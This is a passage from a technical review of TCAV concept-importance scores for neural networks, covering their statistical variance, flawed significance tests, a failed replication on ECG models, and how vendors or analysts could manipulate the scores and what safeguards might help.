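
where $\mu$ is the sensitivity to the average CAV, $\sigma$ measures the noise that a single example contributes, and $N$ now counts all the examples behind the vector. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The picture then casts a positive vote with probability

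$$P(S>0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

If $\mu=0$, the probability of a positive vote is 0.5 for every $N$. As $N$ grows, the sensitivity gets closer to zero but remains equally likely to be positive or negative. If $\mu=0.1\sigma$ and $N=100$, the vote is positive with probability $\Phi(1)$, or 84%.

An input's vote stays 50/50 as examples are added only if its sensitivity is exactly zero. For the vote to be positive 95% of the time, the analyst needs about 270 examples at $\mu=0.1\sigma$ and about 27,000 at $\mu=0.01\sigma$. Whether an input is borderline in practice therefore depends on the number of examples, and a score that levels off at 300 negatives might start to improve again at 30,000.

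### Many runs or one smooth vote

Multi-run TCAV averages the scores of several CAVs. If the runs are independent and each score has variance $V$, the average of $s$ runs has variance $V/s$. Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random pictures among different numbers of runs and confirmed that the variance falls as the number of runs grows. They therefore advise splitting a fixed supply of random examples into many runs of modest size to get a stable score, but using the whole supply in one difference of means to get a stable vector.

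Schnoor and colleagues object to the splitting. In their model, dividing the 100 examples into five runs of 20 lowers the chance of a positive vote in each run from 84% to $\Phi(\sqrt{20}\times 0.1)$, or 67%. The average of the five votes varies less than a single vote, but it varies around 0.67, and adding more runs of 20 only brings it closer to that value. If every zebra had this sensitivity, the TCAV score without noise would be 1, and two analysts who used runs of different sizes would get different scores even after many runs.

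Their alternative, α-TCAV, fits one CAV to all the examples and replaces the yes/no vote with a gradual one. A picture with a clearly positive sensitivity counts as nearly 1, a clearly negative one as nearly 0, and one near zero as about a half. For each picture $x_i$, the method divides the sensitivity $S_i$ by its standard error $\tau_i$ and averages the results over the class:

$$\text{score}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right),\qquad \tau_i^2=g_i^{\top}\operatorname{Cov}(v)\,g_i.$$

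Here $m$ is the number of pictures, $g_i$ is the gradient for picture $i$, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. A very large $\kappa$ gives ordinary TCAV.

When the CAV is a difference of means, the analyst can compute $S_i$ and $\tau_i$ without storing a huge covariance matrix. The analyst takes the dot product of each example's activations with $g_i$. $S_i$ is the average for the positives minus the average for the negatives, and $\tau_i$ is the usual standard error of that difference. In the toy network with two striped and two random pictures, the votes of the four zebra pictures change from 1, 1, 1 and 0 to 0.92, 0.71 (the borderline picture 2), 1.00 and 0.34 at $\kappa=1$. The class score hardly changes, from 0.75 to 0.74.

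Schnoor and colleagues recommend two settings of $\kappa$. With $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$, α-TCAV has the same expected score as multi-run TCAV with $s$ runs. It computes the expected average of the runs' scores, given the pooled vector. This removes the randomness of the particular split, so under the model its variance can't be larger than that of multi-run TCAV. The proof covers whole classes as well as single pictures. With $\kappa=1$, each vote is the probability that the picture's true sensitivity is positive, if the analyst starts with no view about its size or sign.

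The model gives the following means for a single picture with 100 examples, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Method | μ = 0 | μ = 0.1σ |
|---|---|---|
| One CAV, yes/no vote | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.84 (0.37) |
| Five CAVs from 20 examples each, averaged | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.67 (0.21) |
| α-TCAV matched to five runs | 0.50 (0.18) | 0.67 (0.16) |
| α-TCAV as a probability | 0.50 (0.29) | 0.76 (0.24) |

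The column for $\mu=0$ would be the same with a million examples. Both settings make the vote sharper as the standard error shrinks, so α-TCAV reduces the noise from a neutral picture but doesn't remove it. When the vote is a probability, a neutral picture's vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A fixed sharpness on the original scale would make this noise vanish as $N$ grows, but the score could then no longer be read as a probability.

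Whether splitting the examples hurts depends on how strong the evidence is. At $\mu=0.1\sigma$ the right vote is 1. With 100 examples, the expected squared error is 0.16 for one yes/no vote using all of them and 0.15 for the average of five smaller runs, so splitting helps slightly. With 400 examples, the errors are 0.02 and 0.06, because the single vector is usually right, while the smaller runs are still wrong often enough to move their average towards one half. At class level, such errors may partly cancel between pictures with positive and negative sensitivities.

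### The positive examples also vary

The two papers also differ in which examples they divide among the runs. Schnoor and colleagues divide both the positives and the negatives, while Wenkmann and Garreau divide only the negatives and use all the positives in every run. This greatly changes the disadvantage of splitting.

With $n^{+}$ positives and $n^{-}$ negatives whose activations have the same covariance $\Sigma$, the difference of means has covariance

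$$\Sigma\left(\frac{1}{n^{+}}+\frac{1}{n^{-}}\right).$$

Suppose an analyst has 50 positives and 2,000 random negatives. For a single CAV trained on all of them, the factor in the brackets is 0.0205. If the analyst splits the negatives across ten runs but uses all 50 positives in each, the factor for each run rises only to 0.025. If the positives are split too, each run has five of them and the factor is 0.205. The objection to splitting is therefore much weaker when negatives are plentiful and every run keeps all the positives.

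By the same formula, redrawing only the negatives underestimates the variance. With 50 positives and 500 negatives, the positives account for 91% of the variance, but they are the same in every run, so the standard deviation across runs would be less than a third of the true value. Even unlimited negatives would only halve the variance obtained with 50. To include the positives' contribution in the error bar, analysts should also resample them, for example by drawing 50 with replacement from the original 50 for each run.

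### A stable vector can be wrong

Schnoor and colleagues tested α-TCAV on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs labeled by species and attributes. They kept a standard image network fixed, trained a new classifier on top of it with three different seeds, and scored ten attributes for ten kinds of bird. For each setting, they drew 40, 160 or 400 examples 250 times. The multi-run scores came from five runs.

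The results largely fit the model. The vector's variance fell roughly as $1/N$, and the class score's variance fell more slowly. Ordinary TCAV scores varied most. The matched setting gave nearly the same average scores as the five runs and had the lowest variance of all the methods. Smoothing barely changed the ranking of the concepts, so it may be of little use to an analyst who only wants to know which concepts matter most.

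The experiment had no independent record of what the network used, so the researchers treated a more precise CAV, computed from separate pictures, as the correct answer. They computed it in two ways. The first method subtracts the mean of all pictures without the attribute from the mean of all pictures with it. Because some species have the attribute more often than others, this vector may partly represent species. The second method takes the same difference within each species and averages the results.

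The choice between these two vectors mattered more than the smoothing. The two could give considerably different values for the share of a class with positive sensitivity. The probability setting did best when the first vector was the reference, but the matched setting was generally safer with the second. For some smoothed methods, the error against the second vector rose slightly as the number of examples grew. Schnoor and colleagues explain that the random error had shrunk, making the systematic difference between the two directions more visible.

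Extra examples reduce $\sigma^2/N$ but don't change $\mu$. Suppose stripes lower a logit, but most of the striped examples show clothing, which raises the logit enough to make $\mu=0.1\sigma$. The vote is then wrong 84% of the time with 100 examples, 98% with 400 and 99.9% with 900. Averaging more runs would also make the wrong answer look more reliable. The probability from α-TCAV has the same limitation, since it is the probability that the sensitivity to the average CAV is positive, whatever that CAV represents.

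### How many examples and runs

The number of random examples needed varies between analyses. In the income network, the layer, the scaling of the activations and the strength of regularisation all changed how much the CAV varied at a given $N$. Wenkmann and Garreau advise setting the number afresh for each new network, layer or implementation. The analyst can do this with a short pilot, fitting CAVs at two or three values of $N$ and checking whether the variability falls in proportion to $1/N$. If it levels off early, more random examples won't help much, but switching to the difference of means might.

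The right procedure depends on how the result will be used. Someone who will use the vector itself, for example to remove a shortcut from a network, should compute one difference of means from all the examples. On the income data, this also gave the most stable vector for a given amount of computing time.

Averaging a class score over several runs is simple and works with any classifier. Each run should use all the positives and as many fresh negatives as practical, and analysts should report both the size and the number of runs. A TCAV score can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the average of $s$ independent runs has a standard error of at most $0.5/\sqrt{s}$. This limit is 0.35 for two runs, 0.09 for 30 and 0.02 for the 500 that Kim and colleagues typically used. The actual standard error is usually much smaller. In the BERT layer, logistic regression with 300 negatives had a standard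 deviation of 0.15 per run, so 25 runs would reduce the standard error to 0.03. However, runs that draw from the same small pool overlap, so their average converges to a value that depends partly on that pool.

α-TCAV is more useful when positive examples are too scarce to divide, or when the analyst wants to know how certain the sign is for each picture. It needs a good estimate of the CAV's covariance, which is easy to get for the difference of means but harder for other classifiers, and its guarantees hold exactly only if that covariance is known. Even an analyst who reports ordinary TCAV scores can use the ratio $S_i/\tau_i$ to count the pictures whose sensitivity lies within two standard errors of zero. If they make up half the class, the score depends heavily on the draw.

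## When a significant TCAV result is spurious

CAVs fitted to random pictures can get high TCAV scores, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test to filter out meaningless results. The test checks whether the average score would still differ from neutral if the analyst kept drawing new negative examples. Analysts tend to read a pass as evidence that the concept matters to the model, which is a much stronger claim.

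### The test in the paper and in the code

Kim and colleagues apply a two-sided t-test to a concept's TCAV scores from $s$ runs, typically 500. If the scores have mean $\bar T$ and standard deviation $d$, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar T-0.5}{d/\sqrt{s}}.$$

The p-value is the probability of a $t$ at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true mean were 0.5. Kim and colleagues halve the usual threshold, a Bonferroni correction for two tests, but they report dozens of combinations of concept, class and layer.

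With 500 runs, the test rules out very few concepts because the standard error of the average score is at most 0.022. Any average above about 0.55 or below about 0.45 is therefore significant at the 0.025 level, however much the individual runs vary. The "dotted" concept failed the test for zebras at one layer despite a high score, so it must have averaged close to 0.5 there or had far fewer runs.

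The public code uses a different test. Its plotting function, `plot_results()`, compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs in a two-sample t-test, with a threshold of 0.05 and no correction. The chart shows an asterisk instead of a bar for any result that fails the test, which hides the size of the score. Nicolson and colleagues also compare with random CAVs, but they use a threshold of 0.01 and a t-test that allows the two groups to have different variances.

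Random CAVs are a slightly safer reference than 0.5, because TCAV counts a sensitivity of exactly zero as negative. If a fifth of a class's images had zero sensitivity to every direction, random CAVs would have an average TCAV score of 0.4, and a neutral concept's score would differ significantly from 0.5.

### Why more runs make almost anything significant

Suppose a concept's scores average 0.04 more than those of random CAVs, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. With $n$ runs in each group,

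$$t=\frac{0.04}{0.1\sqrt{2/n}}.$$

With ten runs per group, $t$ is 0.9 and the p-value is 0.38. With 500, $t$ is 6.3 and the p-value is below one in a billion. The result becomes significant at about 50 runs, although the model, the concept and the size of the difference do not change. Hardly any concept has exactly the same average as random CAVs, so an analyst with enough computing time can make almost any of them significant.

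The runs share the network, the positive examples and the class's pictures, and differ only in their negatives, so they are not independent evidence about the concept. Adding runs makes the estimate more precise for that particular network and set of pictures, but not for the concept in general.

Even a set of random pictures can pass. Suppose an analyst picks 50 random pictures, calls them a concept, and keeps them fixed while drawing 500 fresh negatives for each of 500 runs. The mean of the 50 pictures differs from the overall mean by chance, and every CAV contains that same difference. If the CAV is a difference of means, the chance difference in a picture's sensitivity is typically $\sqrt{500/50}$, or about 3.2, times as large as the variation between runs. At a layer followed only by linear steps, each run scores 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is

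$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{10}\,z\big),$$

where $z$ is the luck of the original 50 pictures, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The set fails the test only if this probability is within about 0.05 of one half. That requires $z$ to lie between −0.04 and 0.04, which happens about 3% of the time. Roughly 97% of meaningless sets would therefore pass.

Comparing with random CAVs doesn't solve this. Each random CAV is trained with new images on both sides of the classifier, so the scores average about 0.5, while the scores for the fixed set are usually almost all 0 or almost all 1.

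### Random pictures are an easy baseline to beat

Positive examples of a real concept have more in common than 50 random pictures do, including properties other than the concept. If the striped pictures are mostly bright close-ups, their CAV will point in a consistent direction partly because of the brightness and cropping. A set chosen only for brightness would also have a consistent direction. Kim and colleagues correctly expect a meaningful concept to give consistent scores across runs, but any shared property that affects the logit can do the same.

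Pfau and colleagues measured how much the choice of test matters. For texture and great white sharks, which they assumed to be unrelated, they counted how often each test gave $p<0.05$:

| Test | TCAV | Robust CAV |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random directions | 80% | 40% |
| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

The t-test compares two averages, and adding runs makes both more precise, which can push the p-value towards zero. The permutation test shuffles the concept labels and compares one score with the distribution of shuffled scores. Extra shuffles make its p-value more accurate without driving it towards zero. Pfau and colleagues add that the shuffled scores are not normally distributed and that the t-test underestimates their variance.

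The experiment is small. The percentages are consistent with 15 tests (three textures at five layers), so 13% would be two positive results. If the tests were independent, a correct method at the 0.05 level would produce two or more false positives about 17% of the time. TCAV's 60% is harder to explain by chance, but some of those positive results could be correct if texture does matter to the model's shark predictions.

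Shuffling also leaves the baseline weak. A shuffled set mixes positives and negatives, so it has no theme, and bright close-ups would still stand out from it. A stricter test would compare "striped" with other themed sets of the same size and from the same source, such as pictures of wood, water or food, or simply bright pictures. If 30 out of 100 such sets score at least as far from neutral for zebras, the striped score is poor evidence that the network uses stripes, though it may still use them.

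### Scores that pile up at 0 and 1

The t-test works best when scores are roughly bell-shaped or there are many runs. TCAV often meets neither condition, especially in layers near the output, where a single CAV tends to score close to 0 or 1.

Suppose an analyst follows the usage example of Kim and colleagues, with only two scores for the concept and two for random CAVs, and each score is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a one in eight chance that the concept's scores are both 1 and the random ones both 0, or the other way round. Neither group then has any spread, so $t$ is infinite and $p$ is 0. There is also a one in eight chance that all four scores are equal. The statistic is then zero divided by zero, so the software returns "not a number" as the p-value. The plotting function marks a result as significant unless $p$ is above 0.05, and "not a number" is not above 0.05, so this result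 is marked as significant too. The false-positive rate in this example is therefore 25%.

*TCAV NLP*, a tutorial for the widely used explanation library Captum, tests whether positive adjectives matter to a model that classifies film reviews. Each of its five runs uses three short sentences, so each score can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. In each run, one classifier separates the adjectives from a set of neutral phrases, so the "neutral" vector is the adjective vector reversed, and the two scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. The tutorial still compares the two groups of scores as if they were independent samples.

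This counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the adjectives scored 1, 1, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. Testing those five scores against 0.5 would give $p=0.13$. The tutorial's test would instead compare them with 0, 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67 and give $p=0.03$, which is below the 0.05 threshold the tutorial uses to judge that a concept is important for the prediction.

Permutation tests avoid these errors but can miss real effects near the output. At a layer followed only by linear steps, the real CAV and all the shuffled CAVs score either 0 or 1. They are all equally far from neutral, so the p-value is 1 even if the concept has a very large effect. An analyst can avoid this by running the permutation test on the average sensitivity instead of the share of sensitivities that are positive. The smoothed score of Schnoor and colleagues would also help.

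### Hundreds of tests at once

A study with 16 concepts, 6 classes and 5 layers involves 480 tests. If no concept had any effect and each test were valid, a threshold of 0.05 would produce 24 significant results on average. Halving the threshold, as Kim and colleagues do, would reduce this to 12.

A Bonferroni correction for all 480 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.0001, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

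$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{480}\times 0.05.$$

The first $k$ results count as significant, and on average no more than 5% of the results reported this way should be false. That share is the false discovery rate. (Kim and colleagues say that their Bonferroni correction controls it, but Bonferroni is designed to control the chance of any false positive.)

Permutation tests need many shuffles to survive such corrections. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a brain-imaging experiment that found "activity" in a dead fish when the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a p-value that counts the real result as one of the shuffled ones:

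$$p=\frac{1+r}{1+B},$$

where $B$ is the number of shuffles and $r$ is how many of them give a result at least as extreme. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.002. To get below the Bonferroni threshold for 480 tests, an analyst needs about 9,600 shuffles for each concept and layer, or some 770,000 CAVs. This is realistic with a difference of means, but expensive with a trained classifier.

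Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help if the p-values are wrong. The difference of 0.04 with 500 runs would easily pass a correction for 480 tests, and in the shark experiment TCAV's rate of significant results was still 100% after correction. The errors also come in groups, because the 30 tests for each concept in the example share one set of positive examples. A single set of badly cropped pictures could therefore produce 30 misleading results.

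### Five networks trained on the same heart recordings

Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, tested TCAV more carefully than most studies do and still got results that did not replicate after retraining. They used 84 electrocardiogram recordings, each about a day long, to train and test a small convolutional network that detects atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm, in 10-second segments. The network reached an AUC of 0.976 on patients not used in training.

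The three concepts were irregular timing between beats, the share of abnormal ("ectopic") beats, and the distance in time to a change of rhythm. Jennah and colleagues took them from the dataset's annotations and tested each at three layers. For each of the nine combinations, they fitted 200 CAVs, each on a new sample of up to 300 positive and 300 negative stretches, and another 200 CAVs on randomly labelled stretches. They compared the two groups of scores with a permutation test, and eight of the nine combinations were significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

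All three concepts are linked to AF, so a CAV could have learned to recognise AF itself, a case of the entanglement that correlated concepts cause. The researchers therefore refitted the CAVs using only stretches without AF. Six results stayed the same and three changed. They then trained four more networks with different random starting weights and a different order of training data, and repeated the controlled analysis on each. In the table, + means that the concept raises the network's AF output, − means that it lowers it, and "n.s." means not significant:

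| Concept | Layer | All stretches | Without AF | Five networks (+ / − / n.s.) | Paper's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | + | 5 / 0 / 0 | Replicated |
| Irregular timing | Middle | − | − | 2 / 2 / 1 | Reversed |
| Irregular timing | Final | − | + | 3 / 0 / 2 | Inconclusive |
| Ectopic beats | Early | + | + | 5 / 0 / 0 | Replicated |
| Ectopic beats | Middle | − | − | 3 / 2 / 0 | Reversed |
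| Ectopic beats | Final | n.s. | + | 4 / 0 / 1 | Inconclusive |
| Rhythm change | Early | + | + | 2 / 3 / 0 | Reversed |
| Rhythm change | Middle | + | n.s. | 0 / 4 / 1 | Replicated |
| Rhythm change | Final | − | − | 2 / 2 / 1 | Reversed |

Three results replicated, four reversed and two were inconclusive. The distance to a rhythm change was significant at the final layer ($p<0.001$) with and without the AF control, but two of the five networks gave a significant result in the opposite direction.

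The paper's rule made a reversal easier to reach than a replication. A result counted as replicated only if it was significant in the same direction in all five networks, but it counted as reversed if even one network significantly contradicted the first. This matters less than it might, because at least two networks contradicted the first in each of the four reversals. The paper also breaks its rule once, by counting the rhythm-change result at the middle layer as a replication. That result was not significant in the first network, so it should count as inconclusive, which leaves two replications.

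Even so, the networks agreed more often than expected by chance. If each direction were random, all five networks would agree one time in 16, or about 0.6 times in nine combinations. They agreed three times, counting directions that were not significant. But two of those cases are irregular timing and ectopic beats at the same layer, which are hardly separate findings because ectopic beats make the timing irregular.

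The permutation test in this study shuffles the finished scores between the two groups of 200, whereas the one Pfau and colleagues used shuffles the labels of the examples. It therefore has the same weakness as the t-test. With a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group, a difference of only 0.02 would already be borderline significant. Drawing new positives for every run is better than keeping them fixed, but the 300 stretches still come from the same few dozen patients each time, so they are not independent examples.

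A reversal doesn't prove that the first network's result was wrong. Two networks can detect AF equally well but use irregular timing differently, so TCAV may have described both correctly. The CAVs could also be inaccurate. The researchers fitted them with logistic regression, whose weights can point away from the concept. Refitting them with a difference of means would show how many reversals remain. Either way, an analyst with only the first network might have reported that this kind of model uses a nearby rhythm change as evidence for AF, or as evidence against it, when the direction depended on the random seed.

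The study covers one small architecture and one dataset, so it can't show how common such reversals are. Jennah and colleagues say so and present the result as proof that reversals can happen.

### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on what the analyst wants to claim. Retraining is irrelevant to a claim about one particular network, such as a model that a hospital already uses. The analyst should instead replace the t-test with a permutation test on the examples' labels and then compare the concept with other themed sets. The permutation test exposes results that come from too few examples. Collecting themed sets takes more work, but they are the only repair here that addresses accidental features such as brightness and cropping, and they do so only if some of the sets share those features.

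*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists randomised networks as a baseline, but they are a poor substitute for themed sets, because a trained network can respond to brightness too.

For a claim about a training method or a type of model, each network is one observation, even if the analyst does 500 runs on it. If five networks all agree on the direction of the effect, a two-sided sign test gives $p=2/2^5=0.06$, so at least six are needed to get below 0.05. Training six networks is practical for a small heart-rhythm model but not for a model that takes weeks to train. In that case, the analyst should limit the claim to the network tested.

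Every report should give the effect size with a confidence interval, whichever test it uses. In the example with 500 runs, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.03 to 0.05, and few readers would call a concept with so small an effect important. The analyst should resample the positive examples too when computing the interval. If several examples come from the same patient or photographer, they should be resampled as a group.

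The analyst should choose the concepts, layers, number of runs and smallest difference worth reporting before computing any scores, and should correct for all the tests, including unreported ones. Choosing in advance also prevents selective reporting, which no formula can correct afterwards. For example, an analyst who tries five layers and reports only the one where stripes matter to the zebra class has run five tests while showing readers one.

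## Deliberate manipulation of concept importance scores

An analyst who reports only the layer that gives the desired answer is manipulating the result, even if every number is correct. The temptation is greater when people have a stake in the score. A company may want to show that its skin-cancer model ignores skin colour, and a rival may want to show the opposite. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that explanations are so ambiguous that a provider, even without attacking a particular method, can choose ones that an examiner can't contest.

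### Who can influence a score

*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) lists four inputs to a concept-based explanation: the model, the positive examples, the negative examples and what the analyst wants to explain, which for TCAV is a set of pictures of the class. A different person may supply each one.

A model's supplier may be able to change the model's explanations without changing its predictions. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) reports altering image classifiers so that their explanations closely matched a map chosen in advance while their outputs stayed about the same. The experiments covered gradient-based saliency maps, not TCAV, but TCAV also depends on gradients. A supplier could also rescale activations inside the network, which can reverse a filter-CAV's score without changing any prediction.

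Someone who supplies only the class pictures has less influence over TCAV scores than someone who supplies the concept examples. Kim and colleagues made two sets of subtly altered pictures that a network wrongly classified as zebras. The TCAV scores for these pictures had a different distribution from those for real zebras, and the researchers suggested using such a difference as a warning that pictures had been altered. This check would not reveal tampering with the concept examples, which are the easier target.

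*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) studies SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features. It describes a vendor who prepares the data and trains the model, and an auditor who can query the model but receives only the finished data. The vendor can make a feature such as race look less important by changing how the data represent the features. A vendor could similarly influence TCAV scores if it also supplied the auditor's concept examples, which is conceivable in medicine, where expert-labeled images are scarce.

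### Why a few dozen pictures matter so much

Brown and Kvinge call the positive examples a single point of failure. For example, if the CAV is a difference of means and someone alters the positive examples so that their mean activation moves by $d$, the CAV also moves by $d$, and the sensitivity of a picture with gradient $g$ changes by $g\cdot d$.

In the toy network, the unscaled "striped" CAV is (2, 2), and the four zebras have sensitivities of 4, 2, 6 and −2. Moving the mean of the striped pictures by (−1, 0) lowers each sensitivity by 3, to 1, −1, 3 and −5. The TCAV score falls from 0.75 to 0.5, although the model, the zebras and the random pictures stay the same.

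Repeating the analysis with new negatives doesn't remove the effect of altered positives, because every run uses the same positives. Altered positives can also affect many scores, since an analyst may use one "striped" CAV to score hundreds of classes, and other researchers may reuse the same collection. An altered zebra picture, by contrast, affects only its own contribution to one class's score. Each altered positive also has more influence when there are few of them. Altering one of 40 positives moves their mean by a fortieth of that picture's own shift, compared with a four-thousandth if there were 4,000.

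### Unimportant stripes and important corgis

In work published as a 2023 workshop paper, Brown and Kvinge tested this weakness on image classifiers that were standard at the time. They assumed an attacker who could change the concept pictures and had access to the model or a similar one. The changes were barely visible, with no colour value moving by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

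For each concept, they used 40 positive examples and 70 separate sets of 50 random negatives. They measured the average sensitivity of a class's pictures, whereas the ordinary TCAV score is the share of pictures with positive sensitivity. The average can fall a long way without any picture's sensitivity changing sign, in which case the TCAV score would stay the same.

One set of experiments tested whether an attack could make a relevant concept look irrelevant. After the attack, stripes no longer appeared important for zebras, and the importance of "scaly" fell for four kinds of snake. The attack also worked on a network trained to recognise birds. Relative CAVs gave no protection. "Striped" had been more important for zebras than "dotted" or "zigzagged", but after the attack "dotted" scored far higher than "striped" in every layer shown. "Zigzagged" also overtook "striped", though only slightly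 in two of the layers.

In the other experiments, Brown and Kvinge tried to make an irrelevant concept look important. They altered pictures of corgis, dumbbells and bubbly textures so that the network represented them more like honeycombed textures. All three concepts then scored higher for the class "honeycomb" in all six layers tested. Brown and Kvinge wanted corgis to look as important as the honeycombed texture, but their chart doesn't include that texture's score, so it doesn't show whether they succeeded.

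The effect varied with the concept, class and layer. For green snakes, the altered "scaly" pictures lowered the score only marginally in one layer, but much more in the next. Changes aimed at one layer often worked about as well in others. Pictures altered to mislead one network also lowered the score for stripes on zebras in two networks with different architectures, MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer, except in one of the five transformer blocks tested. This transfer matters because an attacker might not have the analyst's exact model, but it was tested on only one pair of concept and class.

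Brown and Kvinge plotted 95% confidence intervals over the 70 negative sets to show that their results didn't depend on a lucky choice of negatives. An analyst who had unknowingly used the altered pictures could plot the same intervals and take them as evidence that the false score was reliable.

### How far the negatives can move the result

The attack on the positives required altered pictures. Someone who chooses the negatives may not have to alter anything, because the choice itself helps determine the vector. In their 2025 paper, Schnoor and colleagues treat a CAV as a random vector and derive its mean and covariance from those of the examples. For the pattern-CAV,

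$$\mathbb{E}[v]=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-},\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(v)=\frac{\Sigma^{+}}{n^{+}}+\frac{\Sigma^{-}}{n^{-}},$$

where $\Sigma^{+}$ and $\Sigma^{-}$ are the covariances of the positive and negative activations. More examples shrink the covariance but not the influence of $\mu^{-}$, which depends on what Schnoor and colleagues call the "rather arbitrary" choice of non-concept examples. A large negative set therefore gives a precise vector whether or not the person who chose it was honest.

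Switching methods doesn't always remove this dependence on the probe dataset. FastCAV and strongly penalised ridge regression give nearly the same direction as the pattern-CAV. An auditor who computed all three from the same dataset would therefore get almost the same answer each time, and the agreement would look like confirmation.

A high classification accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. Schnoor and colleagues predict a CAV's accuracy from the means and covariances of the examples, and the predictions closely matched the measured errors on synthetic data and in a small time-series network. In the simplest case, with equal groups and the same spread $\sigma$ along the CAV, the accuracy is

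$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two means along the CAV. If $D=\sigma$, the accuracy is 69%, and if $D=2\sigma$ it is 84%. Someone could therefore make a CAV look better by choosing negatives that are less like the positives in every respect, even if the vector then represents the concept less well.

Schnoor and colleagues constructed a worst case to illustrate the danger. They manipulated the CAV directly in the activation space to move the sensitivity scores of three classes towards signs chosen in advance. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, two different choices of signs gave visibly different distributions of scores.

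This shows that one layer can contain directions that support very different conclusions, but not that an attacker could reach them by choosing real pictures. To give a pattern-CAV the direction $u$, the negatives would need a mean of

$$\mu^{-}=\mu^{+}-t\,u$$

for some positive $t$. There may be no plausible set of photographs with that mean. Brown and Kvinge also left attacks on the negatives to later work, so neither paper shows how far a hostile choice of real negatives could move a score.

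### Telling manipulation from ordinary fragility

A method can be easy to manipulate simply because it is easy to disturb. Brown and Kvinge provide a useful comparison in their tests of a second method, faceted feature visualisation. It generates a picture that strongly activates a chosen neuron, and uses a CAV to steer the picture towards a concept. The researchers measured how different the generated pictures looked, with larger numbers meaning a greater difference:

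| How they generated the pictures | Distance from first clean run | Distance from second clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Second clean run, with other examples | 0.26 | – |
| No concept at all | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Random noise added to the concept examples | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| Deliberately altered concept examples | 1.39 | 1.34 |

The altered examples changed the output far more than a fresh set of clean ones did. But random noise had almost as large an effect, and the results with noise and with deliberate changes differed by only 0.36. Most of the attack's apparent success on this method could therefore be ordinary sensitivity to noise. Brown and Kvinge found that noise also affected TCAV scores, and concluded that both methods are brittle even without an attack.

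The honeycomb experiment is better evidence of control over importance scores, because noise can easily hide a real effect but is unlikely to make corgis, dumbbells and bubbles all look more important for the same class in six layers.

Nobody can tell from a single misleading score whether the error was accidental or deliberate. Over many sets of examples, accidental errors tend to vary, whereas a manipulator selects errors that favour one conclusion. Suppose a neutral concept has an average TCAV score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15 per run, as in the earlier BERT example. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the highest of 20 runs will average about 0.78, and someone could report that run without altering any examples. If each reported score had to be an average of 25 independent runs, the highest of 20 such scores would average only about 0.56. Averaging therefore leaves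 less room for cherry-picking, but it does not correct the effect of a tampered set of positive examples that every run shares.

### Which safeguards would help

In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) surveyed more than 50 papers. They listed only one attack on TCAV, by Brown and Kvinge, and found that defences had not clearly addressed attacks on concept-based explanations. In 2025, Schnoor and colleagues still left a general study of CAV robustness to future work. No later study seems to have tested a safeguard against tampered concept examples, so the support for most of the safeguards below comes from reasoning or from results with other methods.

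If analysts publish the exact pictures they used to compute a CAV, outsiders can recompute it. This works best with a difference of means, which involves no random training, so the same pictures and network must give the same vector. Recomputing the CAV would expose a made-up vector like the one in Schnoor and colleagues' worst case.

Publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture (a short code that changes if the file changes) also protects the set against later tampering. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) recommended hashes for image collections distributed as lists of web addresses, and added a check to a common download tool. Such checks reliably detect changes made after the hash was computed, but they also reject pictures with harmless changes, and many download programs don't perform them.

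A hash can't show whether the original picture was misleading. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) showed that a company could give auditors a biased sample of data from which they would faithfully reproduce a misleading result. In the paper's experiments, this cut the apparent influence of a sensitive feature by up to 90%. Publishing the test pictures also creates a risk for TCAV, because a supplier who knows them in advance could adjust the model to them. An auditor could avoid this by publishing only the hashes at first, and the pictures after receiving the model.

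A second team can check for tampering by collecting its own examples from another source, since tampering with one set leaves the other intact. But untampered sets can also produce different scores, as Ramaswamy and colleagues found with two ordinary photo collections, so a different score doesn't prove tampering. Comparing the disputed set with several independent sets is fairer. If the disputed set were no different from 19 independent sets from comparable sources, there would be only a 5% chance of it scoring lower than all of them.

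Analysts can fit a separate CAV to each set of examples and report the median score. Suppose four untampered sets give scores of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, and a tampered one gives 0.10. The mean is 0.64, but the median is 0.75. As long as fewer than half the sets are tampered with, the median stays within the range of the untampered scores.

Baniecki and Biecek describe a test of a related defence for saliency maps, in which averaging several explanation methods kept the result close to the original because the attack had targeted only one of them. Averaging different concept methods offers less protection if they use the same examples. Brown and Kvinge's attack disrupts the linear classifier that many of these methods share. The same kind of altered pictures affected both methods they tried, so it is more useful to vary the examples than the method.

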